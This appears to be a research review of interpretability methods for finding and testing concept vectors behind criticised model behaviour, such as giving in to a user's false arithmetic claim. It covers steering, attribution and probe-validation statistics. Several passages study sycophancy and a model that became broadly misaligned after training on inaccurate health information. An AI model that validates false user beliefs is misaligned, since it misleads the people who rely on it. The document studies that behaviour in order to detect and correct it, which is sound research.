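Where researchers extract a concept vector matters, as does where they use it. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* measures the effect of the extraction point on the 512 concepts that Beaglehole and colleagues used, with vectors from a recursive feature machine. Half the training prompts begin with a prefix, such as an instruction to play someone who is afraid of marriage. All prompts end with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the assistant's turn. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of concepts that the vectors could steer depended heavily on which of these four tokens supplied the activations.

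| Token used | Fears | Lovers of a place | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token opening the header | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| The word "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Token closing the header | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
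| Chosen by attention | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

For the last row, the researchers chose the token at each layer whose attention to the prefix reached the highest value on any prompt. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention, because a prefix about fearing snakes should affect a question about fears more than a question about the colour of the sky. This raised the success rate above 90%.

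To choose layers, the researchers counted how often attention from the selected token to the prefix was significantly higher than chance would predict. The count was highest between layers 5 and 20 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama, but the pattern differed in larger models. Steering the highest-ranked layers worked better than steering the lowest-ranked ones, although this test covered only 25 concepts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, steering every layer worked best, so the ranking is more useful for finding the concept than for limiting which layers to steer.

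A criticised answer usually has no such prefix. A researcher could instead look for the tokens that attend most to the user's false claim, but a model also has to attend to the claim to reject it. The researcher would therefore need to compare these conversations with ones where the model corrected the same claim.

Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, search for individual neurons. They average the last-layer activations of GPT-2 large over 2,000 hateful sentences and feed the result back into the model as if it were an input token. They then switch off one neuron at a time and add up the absolute changes in the log-probabilities of a list of hateful words. The neurons with the largest totals are the "concept neurons". This takes one forward pass per neuron instead of one for every neuron on every example. But they don't subtract an average over ordinary sentences, so their vector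 also contains whatever hateful and ordinary text have in common. And because the score uses absolute changes, it doesn't distinguish neurons that promote hateful words from those that suppress them.

### Recognising a concept and writing the answer

Searching from the model's output may lead to different components than searching from a concept vector. Palit, Draye and colleagues compared the two in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce an MLP's output, so that they could trace a result back through a graph of features. Researchers usually trace the next token's score, but concept-targeted attribution traces a probe's score to find which features made the concept readable.

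They built both graphs for the same prompts, then removed features that appeared in one graph, the other, or both. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
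| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that encoding a concept and generating text use separable circuits. The evidence is good for toxicity, but the last row shows that the circuits also overlap. For truthfulness, the shared features affected the probe much more than the features exclusive to it, and removing the exclusive features in Llama-3.2-1B left the truthfulness score unchanged. The experiment also doesn't show that the text became less toxic or more truthful, because a changed token may express the concept just as much.

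A critique describes the model's output, but a concept vector may come from the circuit that recognises the concept. In the running example, the model could use one set of features to recognise that the user is wrong and another to write "5". A researcher should therefore trace back from both the "5" and the probe for giving in. Features that appear in both graphs would be the best candidates for a cause. If the graphs barely overlapped, the vector might describe the conversation accurately but have little effect on the answer.

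Tracing a probe can also reveal what it learned. The toxicity probe relied heavily on two first-layer features, one for insults about people's intelligence and one for expletives and slurs. One of the truthfulness features was active on place names, probably because the dataset contained false statements such as one naming Berlin as the capital of France. A sycophancy probe might similarly rely on the phrase "you're right".

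### Contrasting answers to the same prompt

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, come closest to starting from a complaint. One model they studied at OpenAI sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They sampled 148 pairs of answers, each with one undesirable and one appropriate answer to the same prompt, and estimated how much each SAE feature had contributed to the undesirable answers.

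The estimate uses the same gradient idea as Goodfire's scores for training text, but the loss now measures how unlikely the model finds one particular answer. For feature i at token t of the prompt,

δ_(i,t) = −(g_t · d_i) × ((a_t − ā) · d_i)

Here g_t is the gradient of the loss, d_i is the feature's vector, a_t is its activation and ā is its average activation over many prompts. The first factor measures whether the feature could make the answer more likely, and the second whether it was unusually active. A feature with g_t · d_i = −2 scores 0 if its activation is average, while one with −0.5 scores 1.5 if its activation is 3 above average. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the scores over the prompt's tokens and subtract the score for the appropriate answer, which cancels out features that contributed equally to both answers.

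The team checked the estimates by steering with each of the top 100 features. Many could reduce the undesirable validation or cause it in a separate, well-behaved model. Fewer features had these effects when the team instead selected them by how much their activity differed between the two models.

Unexpectedly, GPT-5 described the text that activated the top feature as political argument. Steering with this feature produced aggressive, extreme rhetoric and increased undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature the team tested did. It also ranked first in a second experiment, on a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. A search for labels about agreeing with users would have missed this feature. Suppressing it to address a complaint about agreement might also change how the model argues about politics.

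The formula could help locate a critique's own vector. A researcher would put that vector, scaled to length 1, in place of d_i and compute the score at each layer and token, without averaging over tokens. The contrasting answers would be those where the model accepted the user's 5 and those where it said 6. A high score at the user's claim would suggest that the concept affected the answer from there, while a high score at a later token would suggest that it entered the computation afterwards. Since the score only estimates the effect of small changes, the researcher would still have to remove the vector at the highest-scoring layers and tokens and check whether the model says 6.

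## What criticism does inside the model that reads or produces it

The searches so far look for the fault a critique describes. A model can also produce criticism, by finding a mistake in its own work, or read criticism that someone adds to the conversation. Researchers can make a vector from any of these three, and each could loosely be called "the critique's vector". The names below are working terms.

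| Vector | What the researcher computes | What a high score would suggest in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Fault vector | Answers with the fault minus answers without it | The model is giving in to the user |
| Noticing vector | Runs where the model corrects an error minus runs with nothing to correct | The model has registered that 18 − 12 isn't 5 |
| Context vector | Activations with the critique in the conversation minus activations without it | The model is reacting to "you agreed with me although I was wrong" |

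The persona procedure produces fault vectors, which could give the opposite result from a noticing vector on the same conversation. If the model accepts the 5 without registering the error, the conversation should score high on the fault vector and low on the noticing vector. If the model corrects the user, the scores should be reversed.

### Errors that models correct silently

The best evidence about models noticing mistakes comes from a study of reasoning models, *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted examples of models recovering from mistakes but found few in ordinary output, so they had GPT-5 write the start of a solution, ending with an arithmetic error, and let each model continue from there.

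In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted text claims that 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter model continued from this, subtracted 6 from 16 and concluded that the owner earns $20 a day. In its final answer, the model added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right amount, $18, without mentioning the mistake.

For Qwen3-4B and three versions of DeepSeek-R1 (R1), the team measured the share of all runs in which the working reached a wrong result but the final answer was right.

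| Model | Error inserted, GSM8K | Error inserted, MATH-500 | Error inserted, rewritten GSM8K | Error inserted, question hidden, GSM8K | No error inserted, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 5.8% | 48.7% | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 41.0% | 68.5% | 41.4% | 1.9% |
| R1-14B | 77.4% | 58.2% | 71.2% | 62.0% | 0.5% |
| R1-32B | 74.0% | 53.8% | 71.6% | 66.8% | 0.5% |

The paper's main text gives 10.8% instead of 5.8% for Qwen3-4B on MATH-500. Both figures are low because this model openly corrected the error in 81.9% of MATH-500 runs. The R1 models corrected it openly in fewer than 6% of GSM8K runs.

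The recoveries also occurred on problems that GPT-5 had rewritten with new numbers and settings, so memorised answers can't explain them. Hiding the question tests whether the model ignores its flawed working and solves the problem again. The R1 models still recovered often without the question, and Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error internally. But the flawed working contains the numbers 16, 3 and 4, so a model that writes its answer step by step could add 3 and 4 again and get 7 without detecting the error.

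The last column matters most for critiques, which usually concern a model's own mistakes. R1-8B's own working was wrong in 17.5% of runs, and its final answer was right in only about one in nine of those. The inserted errors may be easier to correct because they are slips the model wouldn't normally make.

### From recovery to a vector

To compute the noticing vector, the team took 1,000 training questions from GSM8K and paired two runs for each. In the recovering run, the working contained the inserted error and reached a wrong result, but the final answer was right. In the baseline run, both were right. With h_ℓ as the average activation over the final answer's tokens at layer ℓ, the vector is a difference of means:

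v_ℓ = average over questions of [h_ℓ(recovering run) − h_ℓ(baseline run)]

Because both final answers are right, the vector shouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. It could still represent flawed working earlier in the text, whether or not the model noticed the flaw. A probe trained on the same two groups separated them almost perfectly, but that doesn't show whether the model noticed the flaw.

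Phan and colleagues therefore applied this probe to runs that had an inserted error and ended in a wrong answer. It labelled 64% to 68% of them "recovered", compared with at least 98% of the runs that did recover. The team treats 50% as the no-information level and takes the gap as evidence that the probe detects recovery. But a probe that detected only recovery should have labelled almost none of the failed runs "recovered", so much of what this one detects is probably flawed working.

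A new probe, trained to separate recovered from failed runs, also did well on GSM8K, with scores of 0.89 to 0.99 where 0.5 is guessing. This comparison removes the difference in the inserted error but introduces another, because one group's answers are right and the other's are wrong. Suppose flawed working contributes c to the activation, noticing contributes n and a right answer contributes r. The team's vector is then (c + n + r) − r = c + n, while the new comparison gives (c + n + r) − c = n + r. Isolating n would take a double subtraction like the one suggested for persona vectors:

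[(c + n + r) − r] − [c − 0] = n

The 0 stands for runs with correct working and a wrong final answer. These made up at most 0.7% of the ordinary runs, so a researcher would have to produce them artificially.

### Reading the vector and steering with it

The logit lens works like the Jacobian lens but passes a vector straight to the model's final step. The highest-scoring words included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually" for Qwen3-4B, and "Wait", "however" and a Chinese phrase meaning "but actually" for R1-32B. These words fit a vector for noticing errors, but they come from layers 29 and 57, while the team steered at layers 21 and 44.

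In the main steering test, the models read a worked solution and had to identify the faulty step or report that there was none. ProcessBench contains maths solutions, and BIG-Bench Mistake also covers other kinds of logical reasoning. The table shows accuracy without steering and the change in percentage points with steering.

| Model | ProcessBench, unsteered | Vector subtracted | Vector added | BIG-Bench Mistake, unsteered | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
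|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.7% | −4.2 | +2.5 | 54.3% | −3.8 | +3.6 |
| R1-8B | 40.5% | −1.5 | +2.5 | 25.6% | −5.1 | +7.3 |
| R1-14B | 72.1% | −1.6 | +1.8 | 53.4% | −1.7 | +1.3 |
| R1-32B | 75.7% | −2.7 | +2.2 | 54.9% | −2.8 | +2.3 |

Most of the changes are small, but all 16 have the expected sign. For comparison, the team also steered with each model's vector for the input token "wrong". Some of the resulting changes were just as large, but reversing the vector didn't consistently reverse the effect. Adding the noticing vector also sometimes made a model report errors in correct solutions, so part of the gain may come from models reporting errors more readily.

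The vector had a larger effect on recovery from inserted errors. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B's final answers were right 77% of the time without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and slightly over 50% with it subtracted. Results on unmodified problems were less clear. Adding the vector raised R1-14B's accuracy on MATH-500 from 94.2% to 95.6% but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 93.0% to 92.8%. The unmodified GSM8K results are hard to interpret because the paper reports an unsteered accuracy of 57.7% for Qwen3-4B, but its count of the model's final answers implies 96%.

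### Why the vector doesn't identify the fault

The average covers 1,000 questions with different mistakes, so whatever is specific to one mistake tends to cancel out. As a toy example, suppose that noticing a wrong sum adds (1, 1, 0) to the activation and noticing a misread question adds (1, −1, 0). The average is (1, 0, 0), and both cases score 1 on it. The vector could show that the model had noticed a mistake, but not what the mistake was. Vitenko's direction for doubt, which shortened a model's working, had a similar limitation because it didn't separate useful checks from useless ones.

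For the complaint about 18 − 12, a high score on the answer "5" would at most suggest that the model had detected an error. It wouldn't show whether the model went along with the user, misread the question or subtracted incorrectly. A low score wouldn't rule out that the model went along with the user, since it could have done so without detecting the error. The vector would be more useful together with a fault vector, because high scores on both would suggest that the model had detected the user's mistake and agreed anyway.

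It is also unclear how general the vector is. When Phan and colleagues built it from MATH-500 problems instead of GSM8K, subtracting it lowered R1-32B's accuracy on two harder parts of ProcessBench by 20 points instead of 2. All the inserted errors were arithmetic, and detecting a problem with tone or flattery may work differently.

### Activations with and without the critique

The context vector measures what a critique changes when a model reads it. For N conversations, it is

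u_ℓ = (1/N) Σ_i [h_ℓ(conversation i with critique) − h_ℓ(conversation i without critique)]

Both activations must come from a token that the two versions share, such as the last one before the model's next answer. If the critique follows the criticised answer, they can't come from that answer, because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that token and a later critique can't change them. The context vector therefore describes the model's reaction to the criticism. A researcher could put the critique first and have the model process the answer again, but those activations would differ from the ones that produced the answer.

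This vector probably mixes several things. After "you agreed with me although I was wrong", the model has information that its answer was false, that the user is dissatisfied and that it should probably answer again. It may also be about to apologise. All of these could contribute to the vector.

Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, studied the same kind of subtraction for classification tasks. They gave a model a query such as a film review, with and without an instruction or some labelled examples. The task vector is the average difference between the last token's activations over 256 queries. They then split it into three parts:

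v_task = v_recognition + v_learning + v_residual

Task recognition means identifying the possible labels, such as "positive" and "negative". Task learning means choosing the right one. To find the two directions, the team uses the output vectors w, which the model's final step compares with an activation to score each word. For K labels,

d_recognition = Σ_j w_j

d_learning(y) = w_y − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_(j≠y) w_j

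where y is the correct label. Suppose "positive" has the output vector (1, 1, 0) and "negative" has (1, −1, 0). The recognition direction is their sum, (2, 0, 0). If the review is positive, the learning direction is their difference, (0, 2, 0). With ordinary projection, a task vector of (3, 0.5, 2) splits into (3, 0, 0) for recognition, (0, 0.5, 0) for learning and a residual of (0, 0, 2). In layers before the last, the team weights the projection by its estimated effect on the label probabilities, using the same kind of matrix as Shafran and Geva's pullback.

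On two tasks with two labels each, adding the recognition part changed how strongly the model preferred the labels to all other words, but hardly changed its choice between them. Adding the learning part changed that choice and also affected the preference for labels.

Changing the balance between the parts sometimes made a large difference. When Horiba and colleagues added the original instruction vector to Llama-3.1-8B without giving the instruction, the model classified 0.4% of the test reviews correctly. After they reweighted the recognition and learning parts and left the residual unchanged, accuracy was 84.2%. Vectors made from examples usually had much higher accuracy before reweighting and gained less from it. Reweighting along random directions also helped, so this split isn't the only useful one. They also caution that the two parts may not fully capture task recognition and task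 learning.

In the running example, the possible next answers might be "5" and "6". The recognition part would favour both numbers over words such as "Sorry", and the learning part would favour "6" over "5". Neither part is the concept of giving in. If the context vector contains that concept, it is probably in the residual, which Horiba and colleagues leave uninterpreted. Their experiments cover classification, so applying their work to critiques is an extrapolation.

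A researcher could remove much of the mixture by comparing two critiques of the same answer, such as "you agreed with me although I was wrong" and "your answer was too long". The difference would cancel the effect of being criticised, but it would still reflect their wording unless each critique was phrased in many ways. It would also help to include conversations where the user was right, which makes the first complaint false. If justified and unjustified complaints give nearly the same vector, that vector mostly represents being criticised.

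The effect of added text may also fade as the model writes. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, studied a training method in which a frozen copy of a model sees a reference solution and teaches the copy being trained. The solution's influence on the teacher's predictions shrank as the student's answer grew longer. They replaced the solution with a steering vector made from two sets of attempts, those that reached the right answer within a length limit and those that did not, and the vector's influence remained steadier. In one 8-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four maths competitions was 71.9% with the vector and 69.0% with the solution. If a critique's influence fades as the solution's did, a context vector from the start of a reply may not describe the rest of it.

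### Training a model to predict critiques

A critique in the context affects only the current conversation. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use critiques to make a model's first answers better when no critic is present. During training, Llama-3.1-8B answers a question, a much larger Qwen3 model criticises the answer, and Llama tries again. One of their methods trains the model to give the revised answer straight away. The other, feedback modelling, trains it to predict the critique c from the question x and its own answer y, with the loss

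L = −log p(c | x, y)

This loss is used alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. The scores below are for first answers. LitBench scores rate creative writing from 1 to 10, and scores on the other tasks are the fraction of answers that are correct.

| Task | Before training | Reward only | Reward, with critiques in context | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
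| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| MATH-500, trained on DAPO | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| LitBench | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The fairest baseline for feedback modelling is a model that sees critiques but learns only from rewards. Compared with this baseline, predicting the critiques more than doubled the score on one puzzle and added about four percentage points on MATH-500. Some of the gain may come from imitating the larger, stronger model that wrote the critiques.

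Song and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why prediction helps. It covers an early stage of training, with answers drawn from a fixed model. That model scores each answer with a learned representation z(x, y), which is a list of numbers, and a list of weights b:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(τ bᵀz(x, y))

The constant τ sets how strongly the model favours high-scoring answers. In the reward-only method, each answer contributes its reward multiplied by the gradient of its log-probability. A failed answer has a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing, whether the model gave in to the user or made an arithmetic error.

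If a fraction ε of answers succeed, estimating even one component of the gradient takes on the order of 1/ε answers. At the starting scores in the table, that is about 17 answers for Knights and Knaves and 1,000 for Binary Matrix. The successes may also provide little information about some directions in the representation. Predicting critiques can change the representation along these directions if the critiques carry enough information about them.

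This condition is an assumption, so the argument doesn't show that real critiques meet it. The simplified method also omits a step in common algorithms, which subtract the average reward of several answers to the same question. With that step, a failed answer does contribute if another one succeeded.

Even if all the assumptions hold, the result concerns how well training can adjust the representation. It doesn't imply that the model gains a separate direction for each criticised fault, or that anyone could interpret the directions it gains. To predict "you agreed with the user although they were wrong", a model has to distinguish that fault from others. But it could do so only once it is prompted for a critique, without representing the fault while it writes the answer. A researcher could check by training a probe for the fault on activations from the answer, before and after feedback modelling.

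### Comparing a model's activations with the feedback it received

An earlier paper, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024), examines whether a trained model's activations match the feedback used to train it. It defines a "learned feedback pattern" as a change in activations that training causes and that improves performance on the training task.

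In their most detailed test, the researchers trained three small models to write positive film reviews. The reward came from a list of words that people had rated from −4 to 4. The researchers then recovered an implied rating for each word in four steps.

1. Take the five MLP layers whose weights changed most in training, and pass their activations through SAEs.
2. Compare sentences that differ in one word, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful".
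3. Measure how far the positive and negative versions lie from the neutral one, and give the negative distances a minus sign.
4. Train a probe to predict these signed distances, and compare its predictions with the human ratings.

The match was weak. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.093 for Pythia-160m, the only statistically significant result, and at most 0.042 for the other two models. The probes gave the correct sign for 76% to 92% of words, but one gave "precious" a score of −0.81 when people had rated it 2.7. Because the researchers chose the signs of the distances, a probe could learn them from ordinary differences between positive and negative words. The baseline was a probe with random weights, so it doesn't show what the same method would have found in the models before training.

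The probes were at least 99.8% accurate on two tasks with preferred and rejected answers, one for helpfulness and one for toxicity. They only had to classify texts that a language model had graded or rewritten as better or worse. The result shows that activations distinguish the two kinds of text, but not that a model learned the preferences people intended.

The researchers also looked for features that GPT-4 classified as relevant to positive reviews. These were two to five times as active as the average feature on words the probes rated highly. Removing them lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. Marks and colleagues note that their method identifies features associated with feedback but does not explain how those features produce it.

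Goodfire's 2026 work on preference data addressed a related question before training, by predicting which behaviours a set of answer pairs would strengthen. Like the earlier study, it used ratings or preferences, not written complaints. To extend the comparison to critiques, a researcher could train a model on complaints about giving in and then collect new answers. People would judge in which answers the model gave in, and a probe would classify the same answers from the model's activations. The researcher would also need to train a probe on the original model, because its activations may already distinguish the two kinds of answer.

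## Tests that separate a real match from a chance one

Suppose a researcher has made a vector for "gives in to a user's false claim", and the answer that drew the complaint scores high on it. The score might be high only because the vector responds to any agreement, to the phrase "you're right", or to something that happened to differ between two small groups of examples. The table lists tests for these possibilities. The first few need only scores, so a researcher can drop a bad vector before using compute on steering.

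| Test | What passing shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out paraphrases | The score doesn't depend on particular wording | A look-alike may survive every paraphrase |
| Look-alike concepts | The vector separates giving in from agreement, praise and politeness | Look-alikes that nobody thought of |
| Shuffled labels and control tasks | The labels matter, and the probe did more than memorise | Whether the model uses what the vector reads |
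| Random directions of equal size | Not every push of that size has the effect | Whether another concept's vector would do the same |
| Steering | Later layers turn the push into the behaviour | Whether the model ever makes that push itself |
| Ablation | The behaviour depends on something along the direction | Other directions that also carry the concept |
| Dose response | The behaviour changes steadily with strength | Strengths and behaviours outside the test |
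| Side effects | The change is limited to the fault, as far as anyone measured | Anything nobody measured |
| Second extraction method | The result doesn't depend on one recipe | Flaws in the examples that both recipes share |

### What counts as a high cosine similarity

Several of these tests compare two vectors, so we need to know what cosine similarity to expect by chance. The obvious baseline is the similarity between two random directions, which in d dimensions averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Activations in Gemma3-27B have 5,376 dimensions, so the standard deviation is about 0.014. Two random directions would practically never reach a similarity of 0.2, which is nearly 15 standard deviations above zero.

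Real concept vectors are much less evenly spread. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports the similarities between all pairs of its 500 word vectors from this model. They have a mean of 0.032 and a standard deviation of 0.281. By this standard, 0.2 is unremarkable:

(0.2 − 0.032) / 0.281 ≈ 0.6 standard deviations above the mean

If the similarities follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of pairs are more alike than that. Similarities between random directions would vary this much in a space of only about 13 dimensions, since 1/0.281² ≈ 12.7. The word vectors evidently share a few strong patterns. The largest accounts for 18.4% of their variance and seems to separate concrete, factual words from vague or uncertain ones. A similarity of 0.2 between a "sycophancy" vector and a "flattery" vector might therefore mean only that both words are abstract. A better test compares it with the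 similarities for several hundred other concept vectors, made with the same recipe at the same layer.

Searching a dictionary of features creates a different problem, because the researcher keeps only the best match. The probability that one random direction has a similarity above c with a given vector is roughly e^(−dc²/2). Among N random directions, the expected number above c is N times that. Setting this number to 1 gives the similarity that the best match should reach by luck:

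c ≈ √(2 ln N / d)

For 65,536 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the highest similarity expected by chance is about √(22.18 / 4,096) ≈ 0.074. This formula gives a slightly high estimate, and a more exact calculation gives 0.067. The typical similarity for a single random vector is only 0.016. A feature with a similarity of 0.07 is therefore no better a match than a search through random vectors would find, even if its label fits.

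The formula assumes that every direction is equally likely (isotropy). Real features violate this assumption, which can make the formula very inaccurate. If the 65,536 directions were random in only 13 dimensions, the best match would typically reach nearly 0.9. A real dictionary probably falls between that case and the isotropic one. A researcher can instead run the same search for many unrelated concept vectors and see how good their best matches are.

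### Does the vector read the fault?

A paraphrase test uses conversations whose wording was not used to make the vector. For the sycophancy complaint, these should include new questions, new ways for the user to insist, and answers that give in without saying "you're right". Translation is a stricter version because it removes nearly all the shared wording. Yang and colleagues use it to test steering, dividing the average improvement in overall score in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by the improvement in English. If steering raises the score by 0.5 in English and by an average of 0.4 in the other languages, the method retains 80% of its effect. They found that the requested concept often still appeared in the other languages, but fluency and relevance to the instruction tended to suffer more.

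As the earlier toy example with politeness showed, a look-alike gets into the vector when it is more common in one group of examples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) treats an activation as a sum of the intended concept, an unwanted concept and noise, so a researcher can calculate how much gets in. Let c stand for giving in and u for praise, each with a strength z and a direction v. If the noise averages out, the difference of means is

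(difference in average z_c) · v_c + (difference in average z_u) · v_u

Suppose 90% of the sycophantic answers contain praise, compared with 30% of the others. The vector then includes 0.6 v_u. If half the answers in each group contain praise, the v_u term disappears, even if praise and giving in always occurred together in the model's own training data. The test scores answers for all four combinations of agreement and correctness, each with and without praise. The most important comparison is between sycophantic and genuine agreement.

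A shuffled-label test keeps the examples, assigns their labels at random and builds the vector again. If the real vector separates held-out answers better than each of 999 shuffled ones, the probability of doing so by luck is about 1 in 1,000. TCAV's random-picture test uses similar reasoning. Shuffled vectors are harder to beat than random directions because they tend to point where the activations vary most. Yang and colleagues include a shuffled difference of means among their steering methods for this reason. Shuffled vectors are also short, since two random groups have nearly the same average, so a researcher has to lengthen them before steering.

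Trained probes need a control task as well, because a probe with thousands of weights can memorise its examples. The researcher flips a coin for each question and gives every conversation about that question the same label. The probe trains on some wordings of each question and is tested on others. Since the labels are arbitrary, it can only succeed by memorising which question got which label. A probe with 88% accuracy on the real labels and 55% on the arbitrary ones is better evidence than one with 95% and 90%, because the gap is 33 points rather than 5.

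A vector can pass all these tests and still have no effect on the model's answer. Similarly, changing the SAE features that predicted wrong answers rarely corrected those answers. Most of the remaining tests therefore change the model's activations.

### Pushes of equal size

In one of the models that Kelkar and colleagues steered, even random vectors reduced sycophancy, so a steering result needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

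Giving a random vector the same length as the concept vector may not be enough for a fair comparison. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* points out that steering changes both an activation's angle to the concept and its length. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and we add one of two vectors that also have length 5. Adding (−4, 3) gives (−1, 7), which has length 7.1 and has turned by 45 degrees. Adding (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which has length 10 and hasn't turned. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the activation, but a concept vector needn't be. Researchers should therefore also check the length of the steered activation.

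Random directions may also be too weak a control. Shafran and Geva found that only about 1% of the available dimensions have much effect on the output, so most of a random push does little. Shuffled-label vectors and vectors for unrelated concepts are stricter controls. If a vector for "legal terms" reduces giving in as much as the sycophancy vector does, the sycophancy vector's success is weak evidence that it represents sycophancy.

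### Steering that fails or reverses

Average results can hide many failures. The standard method, contrastive activation addition, computes a vector as a difference of means over matched pairs of examples. According to later researchers' summaries, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that this method moved behaviour the wrong way on 30% to 50% of inputs and couldn't steer some behaviours at all. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (July 2026) tested vectors for writing preferences, which are close to what many users complain about. The vectors' effectiveness again varied on summaries and emails from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

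*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 multiple-choice datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat and found that steering was more reliable when the differences between paired training examples pointed the same way. For example, a dataset with the differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) produces the vector (1, 0), and so does one with (1, 2) and (1, −2). Each difference in the first dataset has a cosine similarity of 0.995 with that vector, but in the second it is only 0.45, so the vector describes the second dataset's examples poorly. Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations were well separated along the vector. A researcher can check both properties before steering, but they only correlate with reliability across datasets and don't guarantee that a vector for a new complaint will work.

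Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, offer an explanation for reversed steering. They measure how the loss for a desired first word, such as "Actually" to open a correction, responds to small changes in the steering vector. For a change of size s along a direction e, the loss is approximately

L(s) ≈ L(0) + g s + ½ λ s²

Here g is the slope and λ is the curvature. A direction with large curvature is called sharp, and a small step along it can have a large effect that differs between inputs. Suppose the steering vector is (1, 0.2), with a curvature of 0.1 along the first axis and 100 along the second. The curvature terms are ½ × 0.1 × 1² = 0.05 and ½ × 100 × 0.2² = 2. The second component accounts for 4% of the vector's squared length, but its curvature term is 40 times as large as the first component's. Removing the second component leaves (1, 0),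 which has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original.

The team applied this to four behaviours, including honest disagreement with misconceptions, at three layers in each of three models. They removed the 15 sharpest directions, which held 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. When the models wrote full answers, the cleaned vectors did better than the originals in all 25 conditions tested. For sycophancy, the original vectors had the wrong sign at the first word in all three models. Reversing the sign wasn't enough to fix this, since the cleaned vector beat the reversed one in 8 of 10 sycophancy conditions. However, the paper describes the sycophancy improvement as less damage to honesty, which is a weaker result than making the model more honest.

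Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp directions alone reversed the behaviour in all 36 conditions. This claim is harder to accept because they count a reversal whenever an unwanted first word is more probable than the desired one, without subtracting the unsteered model's preference. By this measure, random vectors produced reversals on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, so the 53% for one Qwen sycophancy layer could easily reflect what the model preferred anyway. The rates of 99% to 100% for sycophancy in Llama are more convincing.

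A single steering test with the expected average result is not enough to show that a critique's vector is a real match. A researcher should also report the share of conversations that moved the wrong way and compare it with the share for random vectors.

### One vector for four tasks

Even perfectly reliable steering would not establish what a vector means. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) describes two experiments on common language models. In the first, Hewitt trained a single vector v that steers for four different tasks, such as making answers negative in tone, each at a different strength. Adding α₁v produces only the first behaviour, adding α₂v produces only the second, and so on. In the second experiment, v₁ and v₂ each steer for their own task, but v₁ + v₂ steers for an unrelated third task.

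These results contradict the common assumptions that a longer concept vector means more of the same concept and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. A toy model shows how both can fail. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and later layers produce negative text when the first is between 1 and 2 and code when it is between 3 and 4. The vector (1, 0) then produces negative text when scaled by 1.5 and code when scaled by 3.5. For addition, suppose a unit activates only when the two numbers sum to more than 1.5. It doesn't activate for (1, 0) or (0, 1), but it does for their sum, (1, 1).

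Steering at one strength thus shows only that later layers turn a push of that size into the behaviour. Other strengths along the same direction may have different effects. If the sycophancy vector makes a model give in at strength 8, a criticised answer with a projection of 2 along the vector does not necessarily contain a weaker form of giving in. The second experiment also casts doubt on the double subtraction proposed for separating giving in from ordinary agreement, because that calculation assumes that contributions are additive.

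An obvious objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors by gradient descent to have these properties, so they show that strange directions exist, but not that an ordinary difference of means behaves strangely. Hewitt anticipates this objection. He sees no reason to consider averages of activations more natural than trained vectors, which steer better, and he asks anyone who disagrees to define "natural". He accepts that some directions may really be linear.

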